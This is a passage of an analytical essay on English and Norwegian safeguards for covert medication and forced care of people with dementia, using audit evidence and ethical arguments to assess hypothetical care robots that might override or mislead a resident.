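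Even an accurate log would miss objections that a resident makes to other people. In Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026), a care home resident known as TW had repeatedly objected to living there, but mainly to people from outside rather than to staff. The council's very experienced assessor could not engage with her and concluded that she was not deprived of her liberty. A social worker later suggested that the assessor had not been able to understand the full picture. A robot would have recorded how TW behaved with it but none of those complaints, so an assessor can't do the job just by reading the log.

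The three robot cases would leave very different records. A robot that washes Margaret against her resistance would log repeated evidence that she objects. If it hides levothyroxine in her yoghurt, the log would show her finishing the yoghurt every morning, and she would seem content unless the home marked each dose as covert.

If the robot misleads Margaret, the record of her care can mislead an assessor too. Suppose the robot falsely tells her every morning that her daughter is coming, and she holds out her arms for the blouse. An assessor might read her calm as consent, though the robot's false statement produced it. DHSC warns that compliance does not automatically mean consent, and a person can hardly agree to her situation if a machine has given her a false account of it. The home should therefore keep the robot's exact words, and the assessor should read them before watching Margaret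 get dressed.

### What to report, and who could object

No English rule specifically addresses a robot that overrides refusal. For a resident with a DoLS authorisation, Bellamy's reasoning covers it reasonably well, because he was concerned with additional restrictions and interferences with autonomy as well as drugs. For a resident without one, the home would have to act on DHSC's advice to refer doubtful cases. The table applies both to Margaret.

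| What happens | With a DoLS authorisation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The home plans to let the robot override her | It tells the council and her representative first, and asks the council to name the task and the force limits in the authorisation | It refers her to the council as someone who physically rejects care |
| The robot gets a new task or may use more force | It asks the council for a review | It refers her again |
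| She resists more often | It sends the log to her representative, who can require a review | It sends the log to her daughter or an advocate, and refers her again |
| The robot gives hidden medicine | It tells the council which medicine, and of any change that could sedate her | It tells her family and the prescriber, and refers her if she objects to the medicine |
| The robot injures her | It tells CQC, the council's safeguarding team and the manufacturer | The same |

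Councils may not welcome this. The Association of Directors of Adult Social Services issued a revised tool in July 2026 to help them decide which DoLS requests to deal with first, and a daily feed from forty residents' robots would be useless to them. The home could send a short alert when a robot first overrides someone and whenever the force or task changes, with a monthly count of pushes and stops. It should not send video of Margaret being washed unless an investigator needs it, because that would intrude further on her privacy.

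Margaret's right to object also depends on the authorisation. If she has one, her representative can insist on a review and go to the Court of Protection without its permission, with legal aid that is not means-tested. If she doesn't, her daughter can complain to the home, raise a safeguarding concern with the council or apply to the court. To apply, she will normally need the court's permission unless she is Margaret's attorney or deputy, and she may have to pay. Norway's county governor receives a copy of each decision to override a patient, but nobody in England has that role for a resident outside DoLS.

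Margaret has a daughter, but other residents may have no family. In Re AR the judge found no deprivation of liberty but wanted "alternative safeguards" for the man's other rights, and Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* reports that he welcomed the council's offer to fund an independent advocate for 12 months. After AG v BMBC, Bevan Brittan's *The secret life of medication* advised councils that arrange supported living, where DoLS does not apply, to build in equivalent safeguards for covert medication. If a resident has no family and no authorisation, a council could appoint an advocate before a robot first overrides her refusal, and give the advocate access to the log and the right to visit while the robot is washing her.

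## How well the safeguards are followed

Nobody appears to know how many English care homes follow the rules on covert medication. The surveys that counted hidden medicines in care homes are about twenty years old. The recent English audits are small and come from mental health services, where doctors and pharmacists are easier to reach than in most care homes. Care home inspectors look for breaches but don't measure how common the practice is.

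### How common hidden medicine is

The 71% figure for English dementia settings comes from *A pill in the sandwich* (Treloar, Beats and Philpot, 2000), a questionnaire survey of 34 residential, nursing and inpatient units in south-east England. Respondents in 24 units said that staff sometimes hid medicines in food or drink. Staff often did so secretly and without discussion, probably because they feared for their jobs or registration. The 71% is a share of units, so a unit that had hidden one tablet counts the same as one that hid tablets at every meal.

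Wright (*Medication administration in nursing homes*, 2002) surveyed nurses from independent nursing homes at eight regional study days. Of the 540 who returned complete answers, 305 (56.5%) reported hiding medicine in food. The questionnaire was largely about residents who struggle to swallow, so some nurses may have been thinking of residents who knew the medicine was in their food.

The best count of residents given hidden medication comes from a Norwegian study, *Concealment of drugs in food and beverages in nursing homes* (Kirkevold and Engedal, 2004). Interviewers asked the carers who knew each of 1,926 patients best whether anyone had hidden a drug in the patient's food or drink in the past seven days. Staff had done so for 11% of patients in ordinary units and 17% in special dementia units, and in 95% of cases it was routine. Carers had a reason to understate the practice, because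 Norwegian law did not then allow staff to conceal medicines at all. A 2010 review that Garratt and colleagues cite gives a range of 1.5% to 17% of residents. No newer survey of care homes seems to have replaced these figures.

The Norwegian carers also explained why they hid medicines. In 54% of cases the patient had refused the drug or spat it out, in 28% the patient had trouble swallowing, and in 10% the carer said only that hiding it was needed to carry out the treatment. CQC now expects an active refusal before anyone considers hiding a medicine, so nearly half of these cases would not meet CQC's first condition. Someone who can't swallow a tablet may need a liquid, or may only need to be told that the medicine is in their yoghurt.

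Staff had recorded the covert medication in only 96 of 241 cases (40%). They had recorded it in 27 of the 47 cases where a physician made the decision, and in 7 of the 30 where nobody knew or had noted who decided. Kirkevold and Engedal suspected that the worst cases, those with no medical reason, were the ones left out of the records.

Incomplete records limit what an audit can find. At the Norwegian rates, staff in a dementia unit with 100 residents would be giving medicine covertly to 17 of them, but the records would mention only about seven. An auditor who started from the records would miss the other ten, and the seven would probably be the better-run cases.

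### Three hospital audits

Three recent English audits could check only cases that staff had written down. Hospital trust staff also did much of the auditing themselves.

In *Looking at Current Practices Regarding Implementation of Covert Administration of Medication Policy* (2022), Kauser, Saeed and colleagues used incident forms to find ten older psychiatric inpatients in Birmingham who received 22 medicines covertly between April and August 2021. The trust had introduced its policy during the pandemic, and few staff knew about it. Nobody had completed the policy's checklist for any of the 22 medicines.

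Hammed, Kinch and Rajamani (2024), in *Monitoring Initiation and Administration of Covert Medication(s) for Service Users*, checked the records of 21 patients on a Nottinghamshire dementia ward against ten standards from a widely used psychiatric prescribing guide. The patients had started covert medication plans between January 2021 and June 2022, after an earlier audit of the ward.

Majkic, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Natural language processing application to identify covert administration of medicines*, wrote software to search the records of a large mental health trust in south London. It looked for "covert" within a few words of "medication" and of a word such as "given" or "took". The team checked 100 of the entries the software found, and 72 described a patient receiving medicine covertly. They then audited 43 patients.

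| | Kauser and colleagues, Birmingham | Hammed and colleagues, Nottinghamshire | Majkic and colleagues, south London |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 22 medicines, 10 patients | 21 patients | 43 patients |
| Best-interests meeting or discussion with family on record | 59% of medicines | 95% | 95%, with a capacity assessment |
| Pharmacist's involvement on record | 32% of medicines | 100% | 77% |
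| The trust's own form or checklist | None completed | 85% gave a review date | Missing for most patients |

The trusts used different standards, so the columns are only roughly comparable, and the samples are too small to rank the hospitals.

In the Birmingham figures, some medicines had a completed care plan but no recorded consultation with anyone who could speak for the patient. Staff had completed a multidisciplinary care plan for 17 of the 22 medicines (77%), but for nine medicines the records showed neither a best-interests meeting nor a conversation with a relative, friend, carer or advocate. Only five medicines lacked a plan, so at least four of those nine had one.

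On the Nottinghamshire ward, most of the records improved between the two audits. Evidence of the pharmacist's input rose from 47% to 100%, and evidence on the drug chart that staff had given the medicine covertly rose from 53% to 100%. Recorded review dates rose from 67% to 85%, though a date on a form doesn't show that the review took place. But evidence that the clinical team had discussed the plan beforehand fell from 100% to 90%, as it was missing for two of the 21 patients.

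In south London, Majkic and colleagues treated a completed covert medication form as proof that staff had met the other standards, because the form requires staff to meet them. Most patients had no form, so the team usually had to read the notes, which makes the 95% figure more reliable than if they had only counted forms. The main gap was pharmacy advice, which the team found no sign of for ten patients. They also found one patient whose family was hiding medicine without any professional's involvement, but records can't show how many families do this without telling anyone.

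### What inspectors have found in care homes

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) rated Hilltop Hall Nursing Home inadequate, partly because of how it handled medicines. *Covert medication of persons lacking capacity in care home settings* (2024), a note on the case by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that inspectors did not always find proper capacity and best-interests decisions in residents' records, or evidence that staff had considered which medicines met the criteria for hiding. Failing to consider this breaks the rule that each medicine needs its own decision. The case covers only one home, and "not always" does not show how common the failures were there.

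The broadest inspection evidence comes from Norway and covers physical care as well as medicine. In 2011 and 2012, soon after chapter 4A came into force, supervisors examined how nursing homes in 103 municipalities gave health care to patients who resisted it. The Norwegian Board of Health Supervision's *Doubt about coercion* (2013) lists breaches in 89 of them, or 86%. Supervisors found widespread unlawful coercion. Many staff were unsure what counted as coercion, how to recognise and respond to resistance, when to assess a patient's capacity, and who should do it.

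A breach could be a gap in training or reporting, so the 86% does not mean that staff were unlawfully forcing care on patients in 89 municipalities. The inspections are also more than a decade old, but they are still the closest thing to a measurement of how well safeguards are followed when patients resist care. Norway had a single statute, a named decision-maker and automatic copies to the county governor, yet staff on the wards didn't know when the procedure applied. A procedure that begins when a patient resists won't start if the carer sees the resistance as routine.

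### Families who were not told

In 2018 Australia set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, into the quality and safety of its aged care. In *Chemical restraint as behavioural euthanasia*, Cain, Chejor and Porock (2023) found seven cases in its transcripts and exhibits in which homes had used, or tried to use, psychotropic drugs to control a resident's behaviour. In four, staff gave the drugs without the family's knowledge and consent. The accounts come from relatives and professionals, who often hoped to change the system, and none come from the residents. The cases don't show how common the practice is, but they show how a safeguard that depends on telling people can fail.

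These residents may have known they were taking tablets, so this is not always covert medication in the strict sense. Staff concealed the drug's presence or purpose from the people who might have objected. One relative often asked whether a man had received extra medication, was told that staff didn't think so, and then checked and found that he had. Another family became suspicious and asked to see the charts, which listed risperidone, an antipsychotic. In a third case, the family had refused psychotropic drugs, and staff gave the resident a patch of fentanyl, a strong opioid, saying he might be in pain, although he had been cleared of pain the day before. When his family challenged this, a member of staff asked how else she was going to manage him.

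In Australia, a legally recognised substitute must consent for someone who can't. In England, the problem would usually be a failure to consult, but Margaret's daughter would still visit on Sunday, find her mother hard to wake, and not know why.

Persistent relatives protected some residents. In two of the seven cases the family blocked the drugs entirely, once with help from relatives who had medical backgrounds. One daughter planned to visit when her mother's medicines were due, to watch for over-sedation. Close to 40% of people in Australian residential care have no visitors, according to an estimate cited by Cain and colleagues, and so lack this protection.

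### Which safeguards fail most, and why

Recording is the safeguard that fails most often in the care home evidence. Missing records also conceal failures of the other safeguards, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a medicine is being hidden can't ask whether it should be.

Apart from unused forms, the pharmacist's check is the weakest step in two of the three hospital audits, and care homes have done badly on it too. *What is the matter with crushing pills and opening capsules?* (Kirkevold and Engedal, 2010) reports a survey of 2,108 patients in 65 Norwegian nursing homes. *Adult Patients with Difficulty Swallowing Oral Dosage Forms* gives figures, apparently from this survey, showing that 23.3% of residents had at least one drug mixed into food or drink, not necessarily in secret, and 10% had one altered inappropriately. The review also describes an Australian study of 160 residents,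 published in 2013, in which staff crushed 75 medicines, 24 of them unsuitable for crushing. Whenever a resident had several medicines crushed, staff crushed them together and gave them in the same food or drink, which NHS Grampian now warns against.

Records show consultation failing less often, at least in hospitals, but the Birmingham plans and the Australian cases suggest that records overstate how well it is done. Least is known about review. Hammed and colleagues counted review dates, but none of these studies counted how many reviews took place or how often one ended a covert plan. AG's sedatives were changed without the council hearing of it, and this evidence doesn't show whether that was unusual.

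Much of this happens because staff are short of time. In their 2024 review, Garratt and colleagues cite one study in which residents needed about five minutes each during the breakfast medicines round, and another in which a nurse described a shift with roughly one member of staff to 40 residents. At five minutes each, one nurse would need more than three hours to give 40 residents their breakfast medicines, even without interruptions. Hiding a tablet is quicker than coming back three times to persuade someone, as the Melbourne researchers also point out, and both are quicker than holding a best-interests meeting.

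The effects of staffing and training are hard to separate. Kirkevold and Engedal found less hidden medicine in wards with more staff per patient and in teaching nursing homes, and thought this was probably because both had more opportunity to educate staff. Carers with more time may also be better at persuading people to take their medicine. Garratt and colleagues found that care workers rarely received extra training in dementia care or in altering medicines. Training by pharmacists did reduce ordinary medication errors, with a pooled odds ratio of 0.37 across five studies, which would cut an error rate of 10 in 100 to about 4 in 100. None of those studies measured whether training made staff more likely to hold a meeting before hiding a tablet.

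Unclear responsibility may be the easiest cause to fix. Norwegian supervisors reported it in their findings on coercion. The Norwegian Board of Health Supervision's *Findings from supervision of administration of medication in nursing homes 2008–2010*, which lists breaches in 51 of 67 homes, reports it too. Doctors' duties to the homes were unclear, and doctors had too little time to follow up patients' medicines. Recording also differed between decisions made by a physician and decisions whose maker was unknown, which suggests that unclear responsibility plays a part.

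Fear of punishment weakens these safeguards. Carers who expect to be punished for hiding a tablet are safest if they hide it and write nothing down. Stricter rules could therefore lead to more secrecy and records that show fewer problems, unless carers also get more time.

### What this suggests about robots

None of these studies involved a robot, so any prediction about robots is an inference. The closest evidence on technology is about electronic medication records, which replace paper charts. Garratt and colleagues found three studies in which introducing them significantly reduced medication errors and incidents. Paper records could be altered afterwards and lacked the secure time stamps that electronic records provide. Some nurses and managers resisted the change because they expected that using several systems would mean more documentation.

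A robot's software could probably improve the steps that only require checking whether something exists. A lock that requires a current authorisation would stop an override that nobody had renewed, and an automatic log would record the overrides that went ahead. This would address the worst failing in the care home surveys, and a frightened carer could no longer leave an override unrecorded. The gains on the Nottinghamshire ward also suggest that staff will complete a record when someone keeps checking it.

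But the software can only check that someone has filled in the authorisation. It can't detect whether Margaret's daughter spoke at the meeting or learned of it from a text message, and the Birmingham plans show that people do complete plans without any recorded consultation. A lock may make this worse, because a carer who needs the machine at seven in the morning has a reason to enter whatever will start it. Managers would then see full compliance, like an auditor who accepts a completed form as proof that the assessment was done.

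Someone would have to check the judgement separately. An inspector could pick ten authorisations at random, phone the relatives named in them and ask what they had discussed. She could also compare the wording of the reasons, since the same three sentences given for overriding forty residents would mean that nobody had considered each resident individually.

Recognising resistance is likely to remain a problem with care robots. Staff who are unsure whether pulling an arm away counts as resistance, as many in Norway were, will be no surer when they choose a robot's settings. A wrong setting would also affect more residents than one carer's misjudgement, because it would apply to everyone the robot washes until somebody notices.

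Care robots could either reduce or increase the pressure to override refusal. A robot that fetches and carries may free a carer to sit with Margaret and try the tablet again, and the Norwegian staffing figures give some reason to hope that this would reduce covert medication. A robot that washes people despite their resistance saves time only if nobody stops to find out why they resist. Hiding a tablet saves a few minutes, but leaving a robot to finish a wash might save twenty minutes a day for each resident who resists, so there would be more pressure to authorise it.

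Controls on one method can also push staff towards another. Cain and colleagues cite research linking a decline in physical restraint in aged care to growing use of chemical restraint, and in the fentanyl case, staff sedated the patient with one kind of drug after the family refused another. If a home's robot stops whenever Margaret pushes it, staff may find it easiest to give her a drug that makes her push less. Whoever reviews the robot's log therefore also needs to see her medicines chart.

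## The ethics of deceiving or overriding a person who refuses

A care home could follow every safeguard and still be wrong to deceive Margaret. The law requires the decision to be in her best interests, and people who agree on all the facts can disagree about what those are, because some care most about sparing her a struggle and others about being honest with her. Re AB, in which a judge approved lying to a woman with HIV, is a good test of both views because the benefit and the deception were both unusually large.

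### What AB believed

Suesspicious Minds' *Would I lie to you baby, would I lie to you* (2018), a post on a legal blog, quotes much of the judgment. AB did not believe she had HIV. She thought she was taking part in a film about it, and that hospital staff took her blood to drink. She believed a celebrity sportsman was her husband and was waiting for him to take her away. Without treatment she was likely to become dangerously ill fairly soon, and her psychiatrist thought she was unlikely to recover from her mental illness in the foreseeable future.

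Mr Justice Mostyn accepted that AB strongly opposed HIV treatment but gave her opposition "virtually no weight". He relied on the fact that she had willingly taken treatment until 2008 and on what he thought she would choose if she had capacity, which section 4 also required him to consider.

His reasoning is persuasive because AB's refusal depended on a mistake about whether she was ill. If she had said she knew she had HIV but was tired of the tablets, it would have been much harder to set her wishes aside. Many refusals in care homes are closer to that, since someone like Margaret can dislike a bitter tablet without having a delusion.

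### The argument for hiding a medicine

Defenders of covert medication compare it with the alternatives. AB was never going to accept the medicine openly, so the other options were to let her become ill or to hold her down every day. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* lists the harms that delaying treatment can cause in acute psychiatric illness, including longer suffering, more self-destructive behaviour and more assaults on other people. It also repeats the view that restraining people with dementia who forget their tablets would be a cruel substitute for hiding the dose. That example is poor, because someone who has only forgotten her tablet needs a reminder.

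In *Covert Treatment in Psychiatry*, Singh (2008) argues that doctors should do no harm but must also "dare to care". He blames the secrecy around covert treatment on fear of professional censure. He thinks disapproval either leads people to hide the practice or makes them reluctantly give up something they knew patients needed. Much of the hidden medicine in the English and Norwegian surveys went unrecorded, which suggests he is right that people hide the practice.

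Some philosophers go further and argue that deception can serve the person's own aims. In *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, a paper about placebos, Pugh (2014) argues that a false belief does not undermine someone's autonomy if she needs it to pursue her own chosen ends. AB was looking forward to a future, and she could have one only if she did not know what staff were giving her. The argument is weaker if avoiding the drug is itself one of the person's ends, as it may be for a woman who has distrusted medicines all her life. The ethicist Rosalind Abdool also argues, in her article *Deception in Caregiving* (2017), that deception can sometimes enhance autonomy. The clearest example would be a hidden drug that restored someone's ability to decide.

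In *Ethical Deception*, Carter (2020) argues that respecting people with dementia as persons can require a carer to withhold the truth and, in limited circumstances, to lie. If Margaret asks for her dead mother every evening, a carer who breaks the news each time is being honest, but only Margaret suffers for it.

### The argument against

Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer at the door. *Caring by Lying*, a philosophical paper on dementia, sets out a more moderate objection from Thomas Hill and Sissela Bok. They argue that a lie takes away someone's realistic picture of her situation, which disrespects her as a person who runs her own life and leaves her powerless against the liar. This applies to a hidden tablet even if she never finds out. Margaret may be unable to weigh the risks of stopping levothyroxine, but if she knew it was in her yoghurt she could refuse to eat it, and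 staff hide the tablet to prevent that.

Hiding medicine from a person who refuses it also hides her refusal from anyone who might take her side. If she were fighting an injection, a nurse might be upset enough to ring the GP, or a visitor might hear her and ask questions.

A person who is medicated covertly may also find out. *Covert administration of medication in food* (Guidry-Grimes, Dean and Victor, 2021) cites a 2002 survey in which a quarter of the patients who had received covert medication learned about it. The rate may be lower among people with advanced dementia, who are less likely to work out what has happened, but nobody seems to have measured it.

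Guidry-Grimes and colleagues think ethicists have paid too little attention to food. A care home resident usually can't decide when she eats or see who prepares her meals, so she has to trust the people who feed her. Eating is also one of the few ways she can still make choices, enjoy herself and be the sort of person she has always been. If she discovers a drug in her food, she may lose all of this along with her trust in the carer, and she stands to lose more with each month of hidden doses.

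They also describe a "deception loop" in the case of a 37-year-old man with schizophrenia, whom they call Mr Jones. His sister hid medicine in his food for a year, and he improved. When doctors later offered him medication openly, he refused it because he had been doing so well "on his own". His sister begged them not to tell him. The doctors could tell him and risk his trust in his sister, whom he depended on for a home, or stay silent and let him keep making decisions based on a false belief. The young woman known as A, whose carers hid her hormone tablets, reached much the same false conclusion about her own body.

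The defenders' argument is harder to trust because covert medication is also convenient for staff. Critics cited in *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* call it a cheap way of managing with too few staff, and hiding a tablet in yoghurt does save time. An outsider can't tell from the act alone whether staff did it out of kindness or for convenience.

A further objection rests on the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which protects equal recognition before the law. A woman with capacity may refuse a life-saving tablet for a foolish reason, while AB could not, and the difference between them is AB's disability. The UN committee that monitors the convention has favoured a strict reading, under which other people's view of a disabled person's best interests can't replace her own will and preferences. Mental Capacity Law and Policy also cites Article 17,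 on equal respect for a person's physical and mental integrity, and Article 25(d), on basing health care on free and informed consent.

### How each side answers

Defenders of covert medication can reply that the alternatives damage trust too. In *Covert medication and patient identity*, a response to Guidry-Grimes and colleagues, Pickering (2021) points out that threats damage a relationship at least as easily as a hidden tablet does. He cites a 2016 Norwegian study in which patients described forced treatment as a loss of self, though some of them felt that their untreated illness had already taken away their freedom. He concludes that covert medication is not necessarily worse than force.

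But Pickering also points out that staff who use force openly can tell a patient what they are about to do and why, which they can't do if they are deceiving the patient. There is evidence that this explanation makes treatment feel less coercive. A person who knows she is receiving an unwanted injection can complain, ask when it will stop and find out who decided.

Openness may be better than deception in an emergency. *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* presents a hypothetical case in which an agitated young man arrives at a hospital where patients and staff were hurt the last time he was restrained. The doctor offers him a sealed carton of orange juice into which someone has injected an antipsychotic. Abdool rejects deception in emergencies and would give such a patient an honest choice between taking the drug and having staff administer it by force. This is still coercion, but the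 patient would not have to wonder afterwards whether his drinks at the hospital were drugged.

On equal legal standing, Mental Capacity Law and Policy asks whether AB's case fits the psychiatrist George Szmukler's distinction between will and preference. Her will would be the settled commitment she showed until 2008, and her present opposition would be only a preference. The post warns that a search for absolute principles could lead to a result that seems entirely wrong, above all to AB herself if she recovered. Szmukler's distinction gives a good answer for AB, but it depends on somebody else deciding which of her wishes count as her will. That is reasonable when a judge can examine years of evidence. A tired team discussing a woman who arrived last month could classify any awkward refusal as a mere preference.

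The appeal to past wishes is also incomplete, because AB's years of treatment showed that she wanted the medicine but not that she would accept being lied to in order to receive it. Most people would probably assume that she would, since the drug kept her alive. Margaret took levothyroxine willingly for twenty years, but that does not show whether she would rather be tired and confused than tricked, which her daughter may know.

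The defence therefore succeeds for AB because she faced death, her refusal came from a delusion, her earlier behaviour clearly suggested she would have accepted treatment, and she was unlikely to recover. It weakens with each of these conditions that is missing. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Covert medication* (2020) reports a hearing about covertly giving an antipsychotic to a 78-year-old man with dementia, which counsel called a "significant interference" with his rights. *Covert medication* would accept this only where there was significant risk or distress, every other intervention had failed, and there was evidence that the drug worked.

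### Two sets of conditions

Guidry-Grimes and colleagues think covert medication can be right when the only other options are to let someone deteriorate or force treatment on them. In her doctoral thesis, *The Ethics of Deception in Caregiving*, Abdool (2015) treats deception as wrong unless a case passes several tests. Passing them only makes deception permissible to consider, and the people involved must then compare it with every reasonable alternative for that patient.

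| | Guidry-Grimes and colleagues | Abdool |
|---|---|---|
| Whom carers may deceive | Someone who lacks capacity | Someone who lacks capacity and won't take the treatment openly |
| Benefit | Enough to justify moral costs that build up over time | A significant chance of benefit, from a drug and dose already known to work |
| Trust | Carers give her other ways to make choices, and let her choose or prepare food where they can | No substantial risk that she will come to distrust her carers |
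| Ending | The shortest period possible, with constant re-evaluation | Staff tell her afterwards if she regains capacity |
| Who does it | Family and friends only as a last resort | More acceptable from someone with a strong, trusting relationship |
| Where | Home or institution, with the risks judged for each | A place where staff can watch for side effects |

Abdool's rule about trust is an absolute bar, which causes a problem in AB's case. AB already thought that staff were drinking her blood, and the evidence was that she would be "exceedingly aggrieved" to learn of the secret treatment. Read strictly, the rule would forbid deceiving her and leave her to die or be treated by force every day. It seems better to treat lost trust as a very serious harm that can be outweighed by the benefit of a life-saving drug but not by that of a mild sedative.

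Abdool relaxes the rule for advanced dementia, arguing that someone who can't hold a belief for long can't lose trust in the ordinary way or avoid doctors as a result. This argument has some merit, but a woman may forget why she is suspicious of the kitchen and still refuse her food.

The two accounts also disagree about families. Abdool thinks a long relationship can survive a deception, while Guidry-Grimes and colleagues think the people closest to someone have the most to lose from one. Pickering objects that their advice would rule out most care in places like India, which has 0.3 psychiatrists for every 100,000 people. In an English care home, staff can hide the tablet in food or drink, so Margaret's daughter need not do it herself.

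### When a robot uses force

This does little to justify a robot that washes Margaret while she pushes it away. People accept hidden medicine largely because it spares the patient a struggle, but this robot would cause one. If force is bad enough to make deception the lesser evil, that is a reason for the robot to avoid force too.

*Who Should Implement Force When It's Needed* (Lin, 2021) classifies covert medication and restraint as two uses of force, meaning acts against a patient's will. The shared label shows only that both need a justification, so a supporter of the robot can't use it to argue that allowing one kind of force makes another acceptable. Injecting Margaret and hiding a drug in her yoghurt can both be against her will, but the defence of hiding the drug depends on how much it differs from the injection.

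Hiding care is also not always better than forcing it. If it were, we would have to recommend slipping Margaret a sedative before each wash, which might make her fall and would leave her less able to object to anything else that happened that day.

A better defence is that the wash prevents serious harm. In Margaret's case, that means an infection in her broken skin. This defence justifies force only if all of the following are true:

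1. The infection is likely and serious, and she can't weigh that risk herself.
2. Cleaning the skin would prevent it.
3. Nothing gentler has worked.
4. The struggle would do her less harm than the infection.

The last of these four conditions is easy to overlook. If she twists while the pad is on her skin, the robot may damage the skin it is meant to protect, and she may spend each evening dreading the night. Even if all four conditions hold, they justify only cleaning around the wound.

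Preventing skin damage is an argument for cleaning Margaret, but it would equally justify a carer in cleaning her by hand, so it gives no particular reason to use a robot. The robot's supporters also need to show that it would clean her with less force, pain or distress than people would. This may be true of the arrangement in Margaret's washing record, where the machine replaces a second carer. Nobody appears to have tested it with people who resist, and until somebody does, the possibility is a reason to run a careful trial.

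Margaret's own values might supply another defence. If she was always particular about keeping clean, she would probably have hated to lie in a soiled bed. But she was also private about her body, which counts against force and perhaps in favour of a machine over a stranger. AB had at least accepted the treatment that staff later hid from her. Hardly any care home residents today have ever formed a view about a washing robot, so carers can rarely rely on such evidence. If a woman wrote at 60 that she would rather be cleaned by a machine than by a stranger, even if she later fought it, her carers would have much better evidence of her wishes.

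The robot at least uses force openly, which is the advantage Pickering found in open coercion. Margaret knows what is happening and can object. But a fair procedure also needs someone who listens and could change course. If a robot plays a recorded explanation and carries on whatever she does, she has been told what is happening but has no say in it.

### May a robot lie to someone with dementia?

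Carers often lie to people with dementia. *Robot Dilemmas*, by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues, cites a British survey of care home staff in which 93.3% saw advantages in lying and only 1.8% claimed never to do it. In an Italian study, about one nurse in ten claimed never to lie. Banning robots from lying would therefore hold them to a stricter rule than most carers follow.

Researchers disagree about what counts as deception by a robot. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes a wide range of definitions. Under a broad one, a robot deceives whenever its signals create a misleading impression. Under the narrowest, it deceives only if its design makes someone believe it is a real person or animal. If Margaret knows she is talking to a robot, its false claim that her daughter is coming would not count as deception under the narrowest definition.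 That definition is too narrow for care, and it reflects a debate that has mostly been about what robots seem to be.

The evidence on deception by robots has the same limitation, since it concerns social robots and robot pets, not robots that undress people or give other care they might refuse. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies in which people with dementia met social robots, and could not determine which design features lead to deception. Redmalm and colleagues interviewed 93 people who worked at 13 Swedish nursing homes between 2022 and 2024, where residents often mistook robot cats and dogs for live ones. Some staff told the truth, some stayed vague and some lied. Each approach had drawbacks, since correcting a resident could upset her and call her competence into question, while lying broke the guidelines.

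Some researchers would allow a person to tell that kind of lie. Wang and colleagues report the view that lies which benefit someone with dementia can be more ethical than honesty. Their example is almost identical to the pretext case, in which a caregiver falsely says that the family is coming soon so that the person will get dressed or washed. A defender can ask why a robot may not say this if a nurse may. The robot would even have an advantage, because it could keep to a sentence that people had approved in advance and would never improvise a crueller one. In AB's case the court approved a particular deception for a particular purpose, and a machine could in principle have carried it out.

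*The use of deception in dementia-care robots* gives reasons to doubt that deception by a robot is equivalent to deception by a human carer. A robot would have to recognise whom it may deceive, and notice when someone is well enough to need the truth. Lies also tend to stop working with repeated use, so carers have to invent new ones, and it is unclear whether anyone would accept a robot that made up its own. If one company controlled what all its robots said, it could need much stricter oversight than any single carer.

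The rules that people have proposed for human carers would exclude the lie about the blouse in any case:

- **Who starts it.** Guidance from the UK's Mental Health Foundation accepts some lies when the carer follows the person's own account of the world. If Margaret says that her daughter is at school, a carer may go along with it. Here the robot would be introducing a falsehood that she had not suggested.
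- **Whom it serves.** The Newcastle Model, a British approach to dementia care, separates therapeutic lies, told in the person's interests, from manipulative ones that make her easier to manage. A clean blouse mostly helps the morning run on time.
- **How serious the need is.** The ethicist Rebecca Dresser ranks distraction below outright lies, which she would allow only as a last resort against physical or psychological harm.

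The robot can usually say something better than a lie. Redmalm and colleagues cite a 2025 study of hospital care in which staff managed distress by changing the subject or finding common ground within the patient's reality. A robot could ask Margaret whether she would like the blue blouse her daughter gave her, which is honest and may work nearly as well. Even this needs care, since a Norwegian study counted distracting residents with photographs during washing as informal restraint.

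Public opinion offers little guidance. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes research that found people accept some lies from robots and reject others. The lies studied included ones about the outside world, like the one about the daughter. People who might one day live with such a robot are better placed to judge, but they have had little say. Wang and colleagues found that others usually make these decisions for people with dementia, and that the few studies that did ask them relied on their reflections afterward. According to Inside Ageing's *Robotic pets spark debate in dementia care*, a University of Queensland team is developing an ethical framework for simulated technologies that draws on the experience of people with dementia. The long-term effects are also unknown. Berlinger and colleagues (2026) report in *Building a companion* that no longitudinal datasets yet exist on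 older adults' use of AI tools.

### The same act by a carer and by a machine

Even if overriding Margaret is justified on a particular night, it matters morally who or what does it, and robots have some advantages.

A care robot keeps to the force limit set for it and does not retaliate when slapped. This could make a justified override safer, but it does not affect whether the override is justified, since steady force can still be pointless. A human carer's unsteadiness is also sometimes useful, because the carer may lose heart and stop.

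A robot's log would also be more complete than the notes of a carer who, out of shame, writes only "washed, settled". But a person in the room can object while the care is happening, rather than after reading the log.

Some residents may prefer a machine for intimate care because it can't be embarrassed or gossip. That is a good reason to offer Margaret the robot but a strange reason to let it override her, because if she is pushing it away, she has, at least for now, stopped preferring it.

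But when a robot works alone, no other person witnesses the refusal. Holding someone's hands while she cries is unpleasant, which makes carers ask whether the wash is necessary. Redmalm and colleagues describe how much work dementia carers do on their own feelings, and relieving them of some of it would be kind. But Margaret would be worse off if nobody else felt any need to question what the robot was doing.

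Margaret would also have no relationship with a robot to repair. After a bad wash, a carer can sit down with her, bring her tea and say sorry, and she can be angry with him. Abdool's view that trust makes deception more forgivable counts against a robot, which has built up no trust, but Guidry-Grimes and colleagues' worry about loved ones supports using one. If Margaret is going to hate whoever washes her, it may be better for her to hate a machine and go on trusting the night carer. This is perhaps the best moral argument for giving a robot the unpleasant jobs. But it works only if she doesn't blame the carer who switched it on, and she has good reason to blame him.

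Finally, a robot makes it easy to repeat a lie. In a 2011 study cited by Guidry-Grimes and colleagues, people with dementia were especially averse to blatant and habitual lies. A carer has to decide each morning whether to tell Margaret, falsely, that her daughter is coming, and some mornings he won't have the heart. With a robot, somebody who may never have met the residents could decide once to have the same lie told to forty of them every day, or 14,600 times a year.

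If a carer sits beside the robot, as Margaret's washing record requires, someone who can understand Margaret is there when she resists. The home loses the saving in staff time, which critics of covert medication already regard as the worst reason for overriding anyone.
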